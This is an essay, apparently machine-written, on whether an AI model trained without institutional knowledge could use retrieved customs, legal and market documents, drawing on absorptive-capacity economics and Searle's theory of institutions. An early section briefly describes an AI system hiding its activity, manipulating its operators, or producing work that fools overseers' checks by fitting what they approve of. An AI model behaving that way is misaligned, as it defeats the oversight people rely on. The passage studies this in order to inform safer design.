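# Absorptive capacity and whether AI models without institutional concepts can use documents about institutions

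## A model without institutional concepts, and the documents it might retrieve

In economics, absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it. Economists theorise that this ability depends on related knowledge the firm already has. Similarly, a language model with a searchable archive has access to knowledge it lacks, but how much it can use that knowledge may depend on what it learned beforehand.

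In an extreme case, developers train a model on physics, chemistry and engineering and leave out everything about markets, law and bureaucracy. This is a domain-restricted model, meaning that its training data cover only chosen subjects so that it lacks knowledge of the others. The developers then let it search institutional documents, such as statutes, tariff schedules and application forms, which state or record how a market, a legal system or an administration works. People write these documents for readers who already have background concepts, the general notions, such as ownership or legal authority, that readers need to make sense of the particular facts. Could the model recognise what to look for, understand what it found and act on it?

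Nobody seems to have tested whether a model without institutional concepts can use documents about institutions. The evidence comes from related cases, mostly ordinary models trained on a lot of text about institutions, and it applies only partly here.

### Why developers might withhold such knowledge

The motive for building a model without institutional concepts comes from AI safety. In a 2019 essay, *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant urged researchers to put more work into advanced systems that do not model people, with no learned picture of what people want, approve of or are likely to do. They argued that people can better check the work of such systems. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network for a city, and engineers check the design before building it. A design that looks good probably is good if the system knows nothing about what engineers find convincing, but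 otherwise it may look good because it fits what they approve of, which makes the check much less useful. Kumar and Garrabrant also argued that an accurate model of human psychology would make it easier for a system that goes wrong to break into secure computers, hide its activity or manipulate its operators.

The essay is about people, but its idea extends naturally to institutions, even though a document like a tariff schedule contains very little psychology. A system that knows how companies open bank accounts and how officials grant permits has many more ways of getting things done in human society, whether or not anyone wants them done. Legal and commercial texts also contain a lot of information about what people want and how they respond to incentives.

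The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio takes a different approach. Writing in TIME, he argued that the greatest danger is unchecked agency, the capacity to pursue goals in the world, and proposed a "Scientist AI" whose model of the world might include human psychology along with the laws of physics. On that view, a developer should remove the model's ability to act but can leave its knowledge. This disagreement matters for retrieval because a domain-restricted model that has search tools and can act keeps the feature that worries Bengio most.

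Withholding knowledge is at least partly feasible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering training data as effective against some undesired capabilities, and apparently more so for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that the effects of filtering in a 6.9-billion-parameter model withstood long retraining meant to undo them. Institutions are a broad domain, but they also turn up everywhere in ordinary writing, including writing about science. A materials handbook, for example, mentions suppliers, standards and prices. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even seemingly independent tasks leak some information about the people who set them. A real domain-restricted model would therefore probably have scraps of institutional knowledge, and a model with none is an idealisation.

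Search tools further complicate the plan, because filtering controls what a model learns in training but not the documents it later retrieves. If the model can make full use of those documents, the filter loses much of its value as a safeguard. If it cannot, the safeguard holds, but the model is of little help with any task that involves an office or a contract. Kumar and Garrabrant anticipated the second problem, admitting that it is not obvious how to put a system without human models to good use.

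### How a document reaches a model

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts its training text well. The knowledge stored in the weights is called parametric knowledge. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how models learn but not what they learn. A developer who deletes every legal text from the training data therefore has no list of the concepts the model still formed from the remaining text.

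The context is the text available to a model while it works, such as an instruction or a document. It affects the model's output but does not change its weights. A model with a customs manual in its context can use the manual for that task, but once the manual is removed, the model is the same as before.

Retrieval means finding documents by a query and placing them in the context. Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, write the chance that a system gives the answer $y$ to the query $x$ as

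$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{d \in D} P(y \mid x, d)\, P(d \mid x)$$

where $D$ is the set of retrieved documents. The factor $P(d \mid x)$ is the probability of retrieving document $d$, and $P(y \mid x, d)$ is the probability that the model produces the answer once it has $d$. To see how they combine, suppose that only one document contains the answer. If the search brings it up nine times in ten and the model reads it correctly three times in ten, the system is right 27% of the time, lucky guesses aside. Better searching could add only three points to that.

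Search software scores documents in two main ways. Keyword retrieval counts shared words, and its standard formula, BM25, is

$$\text{score}(x,d) = \sum_{t \in x \cap d} \text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k+1)}{f(t,d)+k\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the document, $\text{IDF}(t)$ gives rare words more weight, and the rest corrects for repetition and document length, with $k$ and $b$ as adjustable settings. The sum includes only words that occur in both the query and the document, so a document that shares no word with the query scores zero, however relevant it is.

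Embedding retrieval avoids this problem because it can match paraphrases. A neural network turns the query and each document into lists of numbers, which the software then compares. Engineers often combine keyword and embedding search. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, searched the Chinese customs tariff by keyword for concrete nouns such as "polyurethane" and by embedding for descriptions of function such as "for vehicle cooling". An off-the-shelf embedding network was trained on ordinary text, so using one with a domain-restricted model could introduce some of the institutional associations that the developers kept out of the main model.

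An agent is a model that works in a loop, choosing each step based on what the last one returned. *AgentIR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes each turn of a research agent as a piece of reasoning, an action and an observation, where the action is either a search or the final answer. In the paper's example, the agent is looking for a musician and issues the query "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric". In its reasoning before the search, it guesses that a musical subgenre known for a "euphoric finale" is progressive house, and that a country in the EU since 1995 must be Sweden, Finland or Austria. These guesses came from the model's parametric knowledge, not from any document, and they narrowed the search. An agent that had never come across the EU would have had no basis for guessing the country.

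Chen and colleagues' agents only answer questions. An agent with a few more tools can also submit forms, accept terms and pay invoices.

### The furnace part

Suppose a domain-restricted model trained on physics and materials science works as an agent for a laboratory in the United States. The laboratory needs to replace a ceramic roller that carries glass through an electric furnace. The only manufacturer is abroad, and the roller must arrive by a fixed date. The model's archive contains four relevant documents: a tariff schedule, a customs form, the terms of a customs broker (a firm that handles imports for clients) and a ruling on a disputed classification.

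The model would find the descriptions of goods in a tariff schedule easier to understand than the duties. Heading 8514 of the *Harmonized System*, the World Customs Organization's list of traded goods, covers electric furnaces and ovens, "including those functioning by induction or dielectric loss", and the model would understand dielectric loss better than most customs officers do. In a commercial copy of the US schedule by TariffLens, dated May 1, 2026, the line for furnace parts lists the duty as "Free" in one column and 35% in another. A separate chapter contains measures that can change the result, including one that adds 10% with listed exceptions. A clerk would know that the columns sort countries by their trading status, but a reader who expects a table to record properties of the object might mistake two values for the same roller for a misprint.

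U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified ceramic rollers in one case under 6903.20, a subheading for refractory ceramic goods, and silica rollers from a glass-tempering oven in another under 8514.90, as parts of an electric oven. Materials science does not explain the difference, because the second classification depends on the roller's legal standing as part of a machine. The same issue arises in the agency's *Reconsideration of NY 829584*. Officials had treated a burner throat as an adjunct to a furnace, and the importer insisted that it was an integral part, though nobody disputed where the throat was or what it did.

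Vocabulary can also mislead such a model. In a dispute over magnesite nozzles for blast furnaces, U.S. Customs and Border Protection recorded that the entries of the nozzles "were liquidated" on two dates in 1993. In customs, liquidation is the final calculation of the duty on a shipment. A model with concepts of magnesite, furnaces and melting points, but not of customs duties, could interpret "liquidated" as "melted", which fits the surrounding words fairly well.

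A clerk makes many assumptions on this errand without noticing them. A human classifier notes the product's material, form and function before opening the tariff. Zhang and colleagues call this "implicit pre-reading" and had to make it a separate first stage. The clerk's other assumptions go beyond these properties, and the table lists them for the roller. The customs form and the broker's terms in the table are invented but ordinary.

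| Step | Document | What a clerk takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the delivery | None yet | A border is a legal obstacle as well as a distance. The state controls what crosses it, and officials publish the rules. |
| Finding the code | Tariff schedule | A code is a legal category with money attached. "Free" means free of duty; the laboratory still pays for the roller. |
| Checking the code | Ruling | An official's reading outranks the importer's. A decision about someone else's goods may guide this case, unless a later one has replaced it. |
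| Declaring the goods | Customs form | Each empty box is a demand for a true statement. The signature makes a particular person or company answerable for it. |
| Engaging the broker | Broker's terms | One party can act in another's name, but only with permission. Accepting the terms creates duties on both sides. |
| Meeting the date | All four | Offices have opening hours, and a missing paper can hold up goods that have already reached the port. |

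Real cases depend on several of these assumptions. In U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Application for Further Review of Protest No. 1101-93-100055* (1994), an importer had entered carbon goods under a duty-free heading, and customs moved them to another heading and charged duty. In the agency's *Application for Further Review of Protest Number 2002-18-100011*, a brokerage firm filed the protest over heater parts from Malaysia on behalf of an oil company. The agency's 1990s ruling letter on a set of electric furnace parts ended with an instruction to attach a copy to the entry documents, which an agent could overlook even if it got the tariff code right.

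### Recognising, interpreting and acting

The model has to do three things to complete the errand. It has to recognise what to search for, which means realising that distance isn't the only obstacle to getting the roller to the laboratory, and write a query that retrieves the tariff. It has to interpret what it finds, reading "part" and "liquidated" in their legal senses. Then it has to act by picking a code, completing the form, authorising the broker and paying, in a workable order and before the date. These steps correspond to recognising, assimilating and applying in the definition of absorptive capacity, and there is evidence that even models that were taught institutional concepts can manage one step and fail at another.

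Chen and colleagues measured recall and accuracy separately on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard research questions. Recall is the share of the needed evidence that the agent's searches found, and accuracy is the share of questions it answered correctly. With keyword retrieval, the agent Tongyi-DeepResearch reached a recall of 46.83% and an accuracy of 33.98%. With Agentic-R, a retriever trained for such agents, recall was almost the same at 47.67%, but accuracy was 44.70%. For a different agent, GLM-4.7, a larger embedding model raised recall from 66.05% to 68.69%, but accuracy fell slightly from 50.48% to 50.18%. Finding more evidence usually helps, and the retriever with the best recall also gave the best accuracy, but higher recall does not guarantee a correct answer.

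The gap between having a rule and applying it is clearer in customs work. In *HSCodeComp*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) asked AI systems for the ten-digit tariff codes of 632 products from an online marketplace. GPT-5 alone got 29.27% right. The best agent built on GPT-5 with search tools got 46.83%, while human experts got 95%. The researchers then gave three agents the written decision rules that experts follow. One agent improved by less than two percentage points, one did not change, and the best one fell to 43.83%.

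These are models from 2025, and the benchmark may have faults. Zhang and colleagues have a newer system that got 64.2% of the six-digit codes right. They reviewed 226 products on which it disagreed with the benchmark, and they suspect that a fair number of the official answers break the tariff's rules. Every system in these tests had learned from text full of commerce and law, so a complete lack of institutional concepts cannot explain their errors, and the results are little help in estimating how much such a lack would hurt performance. But they do make it unsafe to assume that a domain-restricted model could apply a rule just because it had found it.

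The materials model seems especially likely to make one error that Zhang and colleagues describe. Polylactic acid filament belongs under the tariff heading for plastic monofilaments because the chapter notes give form priority over material, but the tariff also lists the polymer by name, and that entry looks like the obvious choice. Language models that answer without a structured procedure tend to get one consideration right, most often the material, and then write a fluent justification that cites rules but ignores the ones that take priority. A laboratory manager who read such a justification for the roller could easily mistake it for understanding.

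A model can also fail at one step and succeed at the next. A model that would never think to look for a tariff might read one quite well if given it. It might also copy the code from a ruling on an identical roller, file the form correctly and get the part through customs without knowing what a duty is. So a test that supplies the right document measures interpretation but does not show whether the model would have looked for the document. An on-time delivery is also weak evidence that the model understood the paperwork.

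## Absorptive capacity in economics

Economists used to assume that a firm's rivals could use the results of its research for free. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a firm cannot use a discovery productively without revealing part of it. If rivals can learn about discoveries this way, a firm does better to let a competitor pay for the research and then copy the results. Yet many firms fund their own research, and some even fund basic research, although most of its findings end up in the public domain.

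Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, explained this by arguing that firms do research and development (R&D) both to make discoveries and to be able to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. A chemist who works on catalysts can read a rival's patent on a catalyst and see how it could be used. If the firm dismissed its chemists to save money, it could still get the patent, but none of the remaining staff could do much with it.

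A year later, Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, extended the idea to psychology and the organisation of firms. They argue that absorptive capacity depends largely on the related knowledge a firm already has, which can range from basic skills or a shared language to the latest results in a field. They suggest that a firm may do basic research less for particular results than for the general background knowledge that lets it exploit other people's findings or respond quickly to a competitor's major advance.

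### The share a firm can absorb

The 1989 model adds what a firm discovers to what it absorbs from outside:

$$z = M + g\,(\theta S + T)$$

Here $z$ is the technical knowledge the firm gains, $M$ is its own research, $S$ is its rivals' research, $\theta$ is the fraction of $S$ that leaks out, and $T$ is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research. The firm's absorptive capacity, $g$, is the share of the leaked research and $T$ that it absorbs, between zero and one. Because $g$ rises with $M$, a firm's own research adds to $z$ directly and also helps the firm absorb more knowledge from others.

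Suppose rivals do 60 units of research, half of which leaks out, and universities add another 10 units, so the outside pool is 40. A firm with $M = 10$ and $g = 0.25$ discovers 10 units itself and absorbs 10 from the pool, for a total of 20. A firm with $M = 20$ and $g = 0.5$ discovers 20 and absorbs 20, for a total of 40. If the pool doubles to 80, the totals become 30 and 60, so the gap between the firms grows from 20 units to 30. A larger pool helps both firms, but it helps the better-prepared one more. A firm with $g = 0$ would absorb nothing, however large the pool.

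The model also reverses a familiar conclusion about incentives. One more unit of the firm's own research adds

$$\frac{dz}{dM} = 1 + g'(M)\,(\theta S + T)$$

to its knowledge, where $g'(M)$ is the rate at which absorptive capacity rises with research. In the example $g$ rises by 0.025 per unit, so with a pool of 40 each unit of research brings in two units of knowledge, and with a pool of 80 it brings in three. The more rivals leak, the more it pays to do research. The firm's own discoveries leak as well, which pulls the other way, and Cohen and Levinthal showed that the first effect can win. It is most likely to do so when learning is hard and a rival's progress does the firm little harm.

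Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, generalized the model and calculated how much a rival's research is worth to a firm. In the example, where half of the rivals' research is public, one more unit of it gives the first firm $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$ units of knowledge, a sixteenth of the 2 units it gets from a unit of its own research. They applied this to research joint ventures, in which firms agree to share their results, and warned that "making information freely available does not guarantee that it can be freely absorbed". The same caution applies to giving an AI model an archive.

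They also find fault with the 1989 version. In it, $g$ does not depend on the size of the pool, so a firm that absorbs a quarter of a small literature also absorbs a quarter of a huge one. They compare it with a formula from the economists Morton Kamien and Israel Zang, in which a firm with research $x$ facing rivals' research $X$ can use

$$y = (1-\delta)\,x^{\delta}X^{1-\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the difficulty of absorption. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $x = 10$, the firm can use 10 units out of 40. If the pool grows to 160, it can use only 20, where a fixed share would have given it 40. This seems closer to what happens when someone unprepared walks into a large library.

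Their other criticism matters more for AI models. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that the harder outside knowledge is to learn, the more a firm's own research helps it absorb that knowledge. Leahy and Neary accept this when the difficulty is modest, but point out that it cannot be true at every level of difficulty. Preparation makes no difference if anyone can absorb the knowledge without effort, and a little more preparation makes no difference if nobody can absorb it. Prior knowledge therefore matters most between these extremes. Institutional documents probably span this whole range. A price list may need hardly any background, while a broker's terms may be so hard for a domain-restricted model that a little legal knowledge would not help.

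### What prior knowledge does for a learner

The equations assume that prior knowledge raises $g$. To explain why, Cohen and Levinthal drew on research into how individuals learn. People store a new fact by linking it to concepts they already have, so a person with more concepts and more links between them learns more easily and makes better use of what they learn. The psychologists Peter Lindsay and Donald Norman applied this to vocabulary. They regarded a word as a label for structures in memory, so hearing a word repeatedly does not help a learner who lacks those structures. They also thought that people can acquire knowledge nominally but use it poorly because they lack the context needed to understand it fully.

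Some of the evidence comes from programming classes. Students who already knew Pascal learned LISP, another programming language, much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they better understood what the programming concepts meant. In another study, Peter Pirolli and John Anderson found that almost all the students wrote new programs by analogy with example programs, and that their success depended on how well they understood why the examples worked. Similarly, an agent that adapts a customs ruling on somebody else's furnace part has to know which features of the case mattered to the official.

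It is less clear how far general skill can replace related knowledge. Practice on one learning task often improves performance on later ones, which some psychologists called "learning to learn". William Estes thought the term was a misnomer, because the practised learner may simply have accumulated more knowledge and so have less left to learn. A domain-restricted model would have had a lot of practice with tables, definitions and conditional rules. If learning is a general skill, this practice should help the model with a tariff schedule, but if Estes was right, the practice should help only where the schedule overlaps with what the model already knows.

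A varied background also helps when people do not know which field the next useful information will come from, because they are more likely to know something related to it. Cohen and Levinthal therefore argue that some of a firm's knowledge should be close to the new material and some should be diverse. They add that brief exposure is not enough, since learners who stop practising one kind of problem before mastering it carry little over to the next. This suggests that a two-page primer may do little to prepare a model for a statute, though the evidence comes from people and animals, which do not learn as language models do.

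### Lockout, and the advantage of being behind

Absorptive capacity is cumulative because what a firm learns this year makes it easier to learn more next year and to judge which new developments will matter. In the extreme case, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout, a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never again make use of new information in that field, however valuable it is. The firm does not see the significance of signals that would persuade it to invest again, and if it does decide to, catching up costs more than keeping up would have. They cite the political economist Robert Reich, who worried that the chemical company Monsanto could not return to a type of silicon manufacturing once it had left.

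A firm therefore needs some absorptive capacity to realise that it should have more. A domain-restricted model planning the delivery of a furnace roller could have the same problem, because nothing it has learned about distances and weights would suggest looking up a tariff. Cohen and Levinthal expect firms with little capacity to be reactive, searching for alternatives only after something else has gone wrong, such as a fall in profits. A model might likewise begin to search when the roller failed to leave the port. By then the laboratory might have missed its date, but the model would at least have evidence of an obstacle.

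There is an argument on the other side, which is that whoever is furthest behind has the most to copy. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, discuss it for whole countries, using the equation

$$A_{t+1}-A_t = \mu_n(\gamma-1)A_t + \mu_m(\bar A_t - A_t)$$

where $A_t$ is a country's productivity and $\bar A_t$ is that of the world's leaders. The first term is growth from the country's own innovations, which occur with intensity $\mu_n$ and multiply productivity by $\gamma$. The second is growth from imitation, which occurs with intensity $\mu_m$.

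If $\mu_m$ is 0.1, a country at half the leaders' level grows by 10% from imitation alone, and a country at a tenth of their level grows by 90%. But if the poorer country has so few trained people that its $\mu_m$ is only 0.01, imitation adds 9%. Imitation therefore adds less growth in poorer countries if the ability to imitate falls faster than the amount left to imitate grows. Aghion and Jaravel conclude that laggards with little absorptive capacity can fall further behind as the world's knowledge grows, unless governments support education and research. Retrieval involves the same trade-off, since a model that knows no law has the most to gain from a statute and may be the least able to use it.

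### Gatekeepers and bought-in expertise

A firm can use an outside source that only some of its employees understand. When most of the staff have different expertise from the people who hold the useful information, a few employees tend to become gatekeepers, who follow outside developments and translate them for their colleagues. For example, a laboratory that imports a lot of equipment may have one administrator who reads the customs notices and tells the engineers which papers to send.

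Cohen and Levinthal argue that even a good gatekeeper is not enough if colleagues lack the background to understand the translation. The further their knowledge is from the gatekeeper's, the more background they need. Relying on a single gatekeeper also works badly when a field is changing fast and nobody can tell in advance who in the firm will need a piece of information. The administrator cannot pass a notice about refractory ceramics to the right people if she does not know that the furnace team is about to order some.

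A firm can also hire experts, pay consultants or take over another company. Cohen and Levinthal expect these shortcuts to have a limited effect when the new knowledge has to fit in with the firm's other work, because much of what makes that knowledge useful is unwritten and specific to the firm. They cite a study by Denis Lee and Thomas Allen that found new technical staff took considerable time to integrate.

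Cohen and Levinthal expect an innovation built entirely into equipment to spread faster than one that demands expertise from its users. An online duty calculator would be such equipment, because a model could enter a code and a country and get back the amount to pay without knowing what a duty is. How much institutional knowledge an agent needs therefore depends partly on how much of it people have already built into its tools.

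### Later versions of the concept

The concept appeared in more than 10,000 papers, chapters and books in its first twenty years, according to *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines*, and its definition changed over that time. The best-known revision is by the management scholars Shaker Zahra and Gerry George, who in 2002 described absorptive capacity as a set of routines and divided it into potential capacity, the ability to acquire and assimilate outside knowledge, and realised capacity, the ability to transform that knowledge by combining it with what the firm already knows and then to exploit it. An AI agent that found the right customs ruling and summarised it correctly but still entered the wrong code would have potential capacity but not realised capacity.

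Gergana Todorova and Boris Durisin objected in 2007 that this version had dropped a step from the original, recognising the value of new knowledge, which firms often get wrong. They also argued that transformation is an alternative to assimilation rather than the step after it. Learners assimilate new knowledge when it fits their existing concepts, and have to change those concepts when it doesn't. A materials model could easily assimilate an unfamiliar melting point. A column of duty rates would be harder, because the model would have to stop treating a table about an object as a list of the object's properties.

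In other work, absorptive capacity depends on the source of the knowledge as well as the learner. Leahy and Neary mention models in which each firm chooses a direction for its research, and the difference between two firms' directions affects what they can learn from each other. They also cite Magnus Blomström and Ari Kokko, who found that local firms gained most from foreign-owned ones when the technological gap between them was smallest. If that is right, it makes little sense to ask about a firm's absorptive capacity in general. An AI model trained on materials science might be able to absorb much of a furnace maker's catalogue but almost none of a contract.

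### Testing the theory

Cohen and Levinthal tested their model on 1,719 business units in 318 American manufacturing firms, across 151 lines of business. They could not observe absorptive capacity, so they looked at research spending. If firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more on it when there is more useful outside knowledge, and the increase should be larger when that knowledge is hard to learn. The spending figures came from government data for 1975 to 1977. They measured the amount of useful knowledge with a survey in which managers of research laboratories rated, from one to seven, how relevant eleven scientific fields were to technical progress in their industry.

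They had no direct measure of difficulty either, so they assumed that basic sciences such as physics are harder for a firm to learn from than applied ones such as metallurgy, because applied research is closer to what firms need. An extra point of relevance was associated with research spending that was higher by 0.189% of sales for a basic science and lower by 0.080% of sales for an applied one. The difference was statistically significant under every estimation method they tried. Computer science was the exception, an applied field with results similar to those of some basic sciences, which they attributed to its rapid progress.

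In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms also spent more on research where more of it leaked to competitors, which the theory allows but the older view does not. That finding narrowly missed statistical significance with one of the methods. The study shows that firms spend on research as though absorptive capacity mattered, but not that any firm actually absorbed outside knowledge. Its ranking of fields by difficulty is also an assumption.

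Later studies come closer to observing absorption itself. Rachel Griffith, Stephen Redding and John Van Reenen used data on industries in thirteen countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Aghion and Jaravel report their finding that R&D raises both the rate of innovation and the transfer of technology from elsewhere, and that studies which leave out the second effect greatly underestimate what society gets from research. Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen's theoretical paper *R&D and absorptive capacity* uses a model of long-run growth to derive the equations that economists estimate in such work. Leahy and Neary found a study by Katharine Wakelin the most persuasive. She used one set of data to sort exporting firms into innovators and non-innovators and another to measure spillovers, and found that the innovators' exports were more sensitive to spillovers.

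Many of these studies measure a firm's absorptive capacity by its research spending or its record of innovation, which can mislead. *Productivity Implications of R&D, Innovation, and Capital Accumulation for Incumbents and Entrants* (2022) looked at firms in an economy that was catching up with richer ones. Established firms that did R&D gained only from outside knowledge in their own industry, while those that did none also gained from knowledge in other industries. If R&D creates absorptive capacity, the firms that did R&D should have gained from the wider range of knowledge.

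The paper's explanation is that the firms without R&D must be investing in absorptive capacity in some other way. They may well be, but the only evidence that they have this capacity is the gain it is supposed to explain. A theory that can always be defended in this way does not predict anything. It would be equally circular to infer that a model has the concept of a duty because it filled in a customs form correctly, and then to use that concept to explain why it filled in the form correctly.

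One reply is to measure capacity by something other than research spending, and independently of the gain. Cohen and Levinthal named manufacturing experience and technical training as sources of capacity, so a firm without a laboratory can still have some. *Basic Research, Applied Research and Innovation in the Semiconductor and Pharmaceutical Industries* (Lim, 2000) adds a firm's connections with outside scientists and a science-oriented research environment. The choice of measure seems to affect the results. A 2018 review by Tengjian Zou, Gokhan Ertug and Gerry George found a stronger link between absorptive capacity and innovation in studies that used surveys than in studies that used figures from existing records. Surveys may measure capacity better, or managers may rate their firms' capacity highly because the firms are successful.

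Another approach is to treat a firm's capability as hidden and infer it statistically from several kinds of behaviour. Arora and Cohen did this with a survey of American manufacturers. The more capable firms mostly turned their own inventions into products and used outside knowledge to improve their inventive work. The less capable firms were more likely to introduce imitations and, when they did innovate, to rely on outside inventions. Heavy use of outside sources can therefore indicate low capacity. An agent that retrieves fifty rulings and copies the code from the closest one uses more outside material than one that reads two and works out the classification, but it has not necessarily understood more.

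### From firms to language models

The theory starts from the psychology of individuals, so part of it can apply to models without any reference to firms, most obviously the idea that understanding depends on existing concepts. The psychologists were mostly concerned with how people memorize things, but a model that reads a document in its context stores nothing in its weights. Lindsay and Norman's other observation, that a reader can have a piece of knowledge and still lack what would make it intelligible, therefore applies better.

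Absorptive capacity is cumulative in firms, but only partly so in AI models. While a model works on a task, what it has read so far can help with what it reads next, so the general rules of a tariff might help it with the notes to a chapter. When the task ends and the context is cleared, the gain is lost unless someone has saved the model's notes or trained it on them. Without either, the model would have the same difficulty with every customs declaration, whereas a firm that struggles through its first finds the second easier.

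None of the economics of incentives carries over to models. A firm decides how much to invest in its own capacity, and lockout results from decisions that looked reasonable to managers who could not see what they were missing. Developers choose a model's training data, and if they leave out markets and law on purpose, they know what is missing even though the model cannot identify it. They can then put a tariff schedule in its context whenever they like. That would solve the problem of recognition for the tasks the developers foresaw, but it would not help the model understand the schedule or notice a legal obstacle that nobody had foreseen.

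Another limitation of the formula is that it uses a single quantity, $M$, for all of a firm's research. Leahy and Neary acknowledge in their own version that treating R&D as homogeneous is a simplification. A domain-restricted AI model would have an enormous stock of knowledge, nearly all of it unrelated to institutions. If all of that knowledge counts towards $g$, the AI model should absorb institutional documents well, but if only knowledge of institutions counts, it should absorb almost nothing. Cohen and Levinthal say that prior knowledge must be related, but the formula has no measure of how related materials science is to customs law.

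The evidence on firms cannot settle this, because no firm resembles the domain-restricted model. Every company in these studies employed adults who had used money, signed contracts and dealt with officials, including the companies that did no research and still gained from outside knowledge. The studies compare firms with a little specialised knowledge to firms with a lot, and all of them share a general background. The worked example can set $g$ to zero, but none of the data come from firms near that point.

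Gatekeepers need an organisation, but developers can build an organisation out of several models. An ordinary model with knowledge of commercial law could read the broker's terms and explain them more simply to the materials model. If Cohen and Levinthal are right about groups, the materials model would still need some background to follow the explanation. The ordinary model could avoid this problem by giving plain instructions, such as which code to enter and which box to sign. But then the system would contain the institutional knowledge the developers had tried to keep out, and the developers would have to check the gatekeeper as carefully as any other model with knowledge of how offices and contracts work.

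## What it means to lack a concept of a market, a law or an office

If a firm's staff already know what it is to owe money, most of what they have to learn about customs is detail. A domain-restricted model could lack something more basic, and how much a document helps depends on what the model lacks.

### Four kinds of gap

Suppose the laboratory's model cannot work out the cost of importing the furnace roller. It may lack a fact, such as this year's duty rate, which it can look up in the tariff schedule if it understands the rest of the schedule. Or it may lack a word, such as "consignee", which means the person or firm to whom a carrier delivers goods. A reader who already understands deliveries needs only that definition.

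Liability is harder because it is a concept. A dictionary definition such as "legal responsibility for a loss or a debt" wouldn't help a reader who has no idea of legal responsibility. To use the concept, the model would have to work out who must pay when the roller arrives cracked. That depends on what the parties agreed and whether anyone was careless, and the answer may be a firm whose staff never touched the roller. A model without the concept might instead look for the physical cause of the crack. This would often pick out the right party, which makes the missing concept easy to overlook.

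The model may also lack a practical skill, such as knowing which official to ask. An experienced clerk knows that the officer who answers the telephone can't change a classification but can say who handles ceramics. Much of this knowledge is unwritten, so there may be no document to retrieve. A model could therefore understand liability and still ask the wrong office.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes concepts from facts. A concept consists of rules that describe objects, so someone who understands what a haiku is can classify a poem they have never seen. A fact, such as the year Abraham Lincoln was born, provides no such rule. One document can therefore supply a complete fact, but it supplies a concept only if the reader goes on to apply the rule to cases outside the document.

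Research on retrieval seems to concentrate on missing facts, which are convenient to study because a program can mark the short answers and researchers can check that the passage contains them. The ordinary models they use also have most of the background concepts already. Even the open-book test in *Deep Ignorance*, which used models trained on filtered biology data, asked questions meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the passage. A similar customs test might ask for the duty on furnace parts, and a domain-restricted model could pass it by finding the right line.

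### Searle's account of institutional facts

The philosopher John Searle developed an influential theory of how money and property differ from rocks and rivers. Searle (2007), in *What Is an Institution?*, defines an institution as a collectively accepted system of rules that lets people create institutional facts. The rules typically have the form "X counts as Y in C". For example, a piece of printed paper (X) counts as a twenty-dollar bill (Y) in the United States (C). This formula covers promises, marriages and grocery stores as well as hospitals and large companies.

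Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, compares a banknote with a knife. The knife cuts because of its physical structure, but a shop accepts the banknote only because people collectively accept its status as money. Searle calls a role that depends on such acceptance a status function. Status functions come with rights, duties and permissions, which give people reasons to act that do not depend on what they want. For example, Searle had promised a journal an article, so he had a reason to write it whether or not he felt like it.

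A materials model contains only physical information about the roller, the same kind of information that explains the knife. It could predict how the roller will expand and when it will crack, but nobody could find out who owns the roller by measuring it.

Searle also distinguishes regulative rules from constitutive rules. Regulative rules govern behaviour that exists anyway, as the rule about driving on the right governs driving. Constitutive rules create something new, such as ownership. Without them, people could drive cars but not own them. Institutional documents mix the two. A customs form might include the instruction "submit within ten days", which is regulative, and the sentence "the signatory is the importer", which is constitutive. Signing the form makes the second sentence true, but a model without institutional concepts could read it as a description and search the archive for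 evidence to support it.

The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala argue that constitutive rules reduce to regulative ones. In their simplified version of property, two people each use a piece of land if they occupied it first and leave it alone if the other person did. If Hindriks and Guala are right, a domain-restricted model is better prepared for institutions than it seems, because laboratory protocols are full of conditional instructions and it could learn institutions as further instructions of that kind.

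Searle replies that no right follows from these instructions. An owner may use the land but is not required to, and Hindriks and Guala use the word "right" only when they summarise the strategies. The difference would matter to an agent when its instructions do not cover a case. Suppose the first occupier goes abroad and wants to lend the land to a cousin. Someone who understands ownership can see that this is probably allowed, but someone with only the two strategies has no basis for deciding. A model's lack of the concept would therefore show only in unusual cases.

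Barry Smith raised a different objection in his exchange with Searle, *The Construction of Social Reality*. Searle had written that even a blip on a computer disk can be money. Smith answered that the blip represents money, and that Searle had confused a thing with the record of it. An AI agent rarely handles anything except records, so it would need to understand this difference. For example, if a clerk mistypes the balance of a customs account, the laboratory still owes the same amount.

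Markets may be easier to understand than laws or offices. The economist Carl Menger explained money as the unplanned result of traders preferring goods they could easily pass on. Tieffenbach points out that this account has no place for collective intentionality, the "we" that assigns a status in Searle's theory. If Menger is right, a model that understood how individuals pursue what they want might reconstruct much of a market without any concept of a government. Searle would doubt this. He complains that the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory, begins with a warden making an offer to two prisoners, and that nobody asks what a warden or an offer is. The mathematics describes choices within an institution without explaining the institution.

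### What a customs duty depends on

A customs duty is a charge on goods that enter a country. Searle's formula helps to show how many other concepts this idea depends on. The table applies the formula to the roller in simplified form.

| X | counts as Y | in context C |
|---|---|---|
| Land up to an agreed line | The territory of a state | Relations between states |
| A text that a legislature has passed | A law | That territory |
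| A person whom the government has appointed | A customs officer | The officer's time in the post |
| A roller that crosses the line | An import | Customs law |
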